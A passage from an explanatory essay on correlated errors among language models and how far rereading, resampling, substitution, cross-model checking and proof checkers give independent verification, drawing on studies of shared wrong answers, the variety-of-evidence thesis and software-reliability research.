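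Models from different companies aren't necessarily different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because question writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so two people who don't know the answer would also agree more than a third of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy, because two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Another possible explanation comes from Knight and Leveson, who suggested that testing may remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the common ones, which come from real difficulties in the problem. If training does something similar, better models would make fewer errors, but a larger share of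 those errors would be common to all of them.

Shared errors also distort checking. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge and counted other models' answers as right when they matched the judge's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a shared wrong answer counted as right. They underrated models more accurate than themselves.

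Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined whether agreement among answers is a sign of correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in the 2025 GPT-4.1 family. On the science questions of GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement provided almost no additional evidence that an answer was correct.

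Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when participants asked for step-by-step reasoning. The majority answer was wrong 42% of the time overall, but 28% of the time when agreement was high. In a smaller follow-up with three Claude models, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected from each model's own answer patterns, though only for the two smaller model sizes.

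If company names are a poor guide, something else might predict which models fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried file compression. A compression program shortens text by storing repeated patterns only once, so two replies with many patterns in common take less space together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed length of reply x, and xy is the two replies joined, the distance between them is

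[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two replies that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 180 bytes together have a distance of (180 − 100)/120, or 0.67. Tieman and Markou adjusted for how often each character appears, averaged the results over 100 open-ended prompts, and compared 38 models in pairs. They also measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests. Their baseline is stricter than random guessing because it accounts for each model's error rate and how often other models choose each question's wrong answers.

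Pairs of models whose writing had less in common shared fewer failures. After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten tests. Differences in meaning alone had no clear relationship with shared failures (−0.019). The effect of writing was modest: excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 in the most similar pairs to 0.086 in the least similar, where zero means no more agreement than the baseline. Choosing models whose writing differs might reduce shared errors, but even the least similar pairs still had many.

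### When one source is better than two

Philosophers of science discuss a general version of this question through the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of uniform evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions to the thesis in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

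In their model, an instrument is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise its readings are random, and each is positive with probability a. A scientist has one positive reading and can get another from the same instrument or from a different one. If the second reading is also positive, it gives more support when it comes from a different instrument only if

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

When r and a are both 0.2, the left side is −0.28, so reusing the same instrument is better. An unreliable instrument would give two positive readings in a row only 4% of the time, so two positive readings suggest that the instrument is reliable.

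Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased, not random. A biased instrument that gives one false positive will give another. If a hypothesis starts at 50% and r and a are both 0.2, one positive reading that tests it directly raises its probability to 69%. The table shows its probability after two such readings.

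| Source of the second reading | Unreliable readings are random | Unreliable readings are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Same instrument | 88% | 69% |
| Different instrument | 84% | 84% |

A second reading from a biased instrument adds no information. Language models probably fall between the two columns, because their verdicts on some answers change from sample to sample, but a flawed Nemotron proof passed every check. Claveau's assumption is much closer to the truth for errors like that, so repeated approval shouldn't increase anyone's confidence.

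Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, separate two kinds of variety. Evidence can come from sources whose faults are unrelated, or it can concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In their model, sources with unrelated faults always give more support, all else being equal. But testing different consequences can give less support than testing one consequence twice, even if the source is probably reliable. This can happen when the consequences are unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, because two positive reports then make it more likely that the source gives positive reports whether or not they are true. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb." *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* allows for both random error and partial bias, and still finds exceptions, but fewer.

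This particular exception shouldn't matter when checking mathematics. A right answer must meet every condition in the question, and if a true hypothesis guarantees its consequences, then under Claveau and Grenier's formulas, testing two different consequences is always better than testing one twice. For the car trip, it is therefore better to check both the total distance and the total time than to check the distance twice.

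### Five checks compared

The table applies the three definitions to five common checks. Each entry describes the usual case, since the details of a prompt can change it.

| Check | Statistical | Procedural | Evidential | Errors it tends to share with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the solution | Weakly | No | Partly, if the model compares each line with the question | Wrong methods, misreadings, bias towards the earlier answer |
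| Fresh attempt by the same model | For slips | No | Yes, since the new answer may differ | Habitual errors |
| Substitution | Partly | Yes, though the model is the same | Yes, if a wrong answer would break a condition | Misreadings |
| Another model | Partly | Yes, though the method may be the same | Yes, if it works from the question | Errors on hard or misleading questions |
| Proof checker | For invalid steps | Yes | Yes | A wrong translation of the question |

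The evidential column depends most on how the check is set up. A second model that only reads the answer and approves it has used no evidence that could contradict it. MirageCheck addresses this by having the model examine the image with both candidate answers hidden. The entry for substitution in the statistical column is the least certain because direct measurements are lacking.

### Whether independence is relative to a kind of error

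Several entries in the table hold for some errors and not for others, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a solver makes 100 errors, of which 60 are slips and 40 are misreadings. A fresh attempt goes wrong again on 10% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings, so it misses 6 + 36 = 42 errors. Suppose also that fresh attempts are independent within each group. If they were independent across all 100 errors, two attempts would both miss about 18, but they both miss about 33, nearly all of them misreadings. The dependence comes entirely from mixing the groups, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

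Engineering examples show that a check's value depends on the kind of fault. Littlewood and colleagues describe a follow-up by Ammann and Knight, who took inputs that made the anti-missile programs fail, altered them slightly and ran the same programs again. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. In Tandem computers, two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only when a machine was in a particular state. Identical copies would not protect against a wrong formula. Aircraft carry instruments that measure speed by different physical principles, which protects against a broken sensor but not against two programmers making the same mistake in processing the readings.

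It seems to make little sense to call a check independent without naming the errors it is independent for. One objection is that users rarely know what kind of error they face, and to decide whether to trust an answer, they need to know how often wrong answers get through, whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson took this view of their own data, writing that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input."

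A more serious objection is that the claim can become trivial. If every question counts as its own kind of error, all separate samples from a model count as independent, even when they repeat the same mistake across many questions. The claim is useful only if the kinds of error are broad and someone can recognise them before running the check. Zhu and colleagues' division into stubborn, inconsistent and sporadic errors meets that condition, since it depends only on how a model's answers vary over repeated attempts. Misreadings are harder to identify in advance.

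The single overall rate also has a weakness, because it changes with the mix of errors. If the solver in the example improves until its errors are 20% slips and 80% misreadings, the same fresh attempt misses 74% of them instead of 42%. Rajput and colleagues saw a change in this direction when GPT-4o-mini checked larger solvers, but they didn't sort the errors by kind.

Low rates also take many wrong answers to measure. To show with 99% confidence that two checks together let through fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000, researchers would have to test them on about 4,600 wrong answers and find that none passes both. This follows from the arithmetic that Littlewood and colleagues use for safety systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can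 establish that separately written programs fail independently.

An overall rate is still the right measure for a user who has a fixed solver, a fixed type of question and enough known errors to count. Sorting errors by kind is more useful for deciding which check to add. If a model's remaining errors are mostly misreadings, a tenth sample or a proof checker will probably catch few of them. Having another model restate the question without seeing the first interpretation looks more promising, though that model may misread the same ambiguous sentence.
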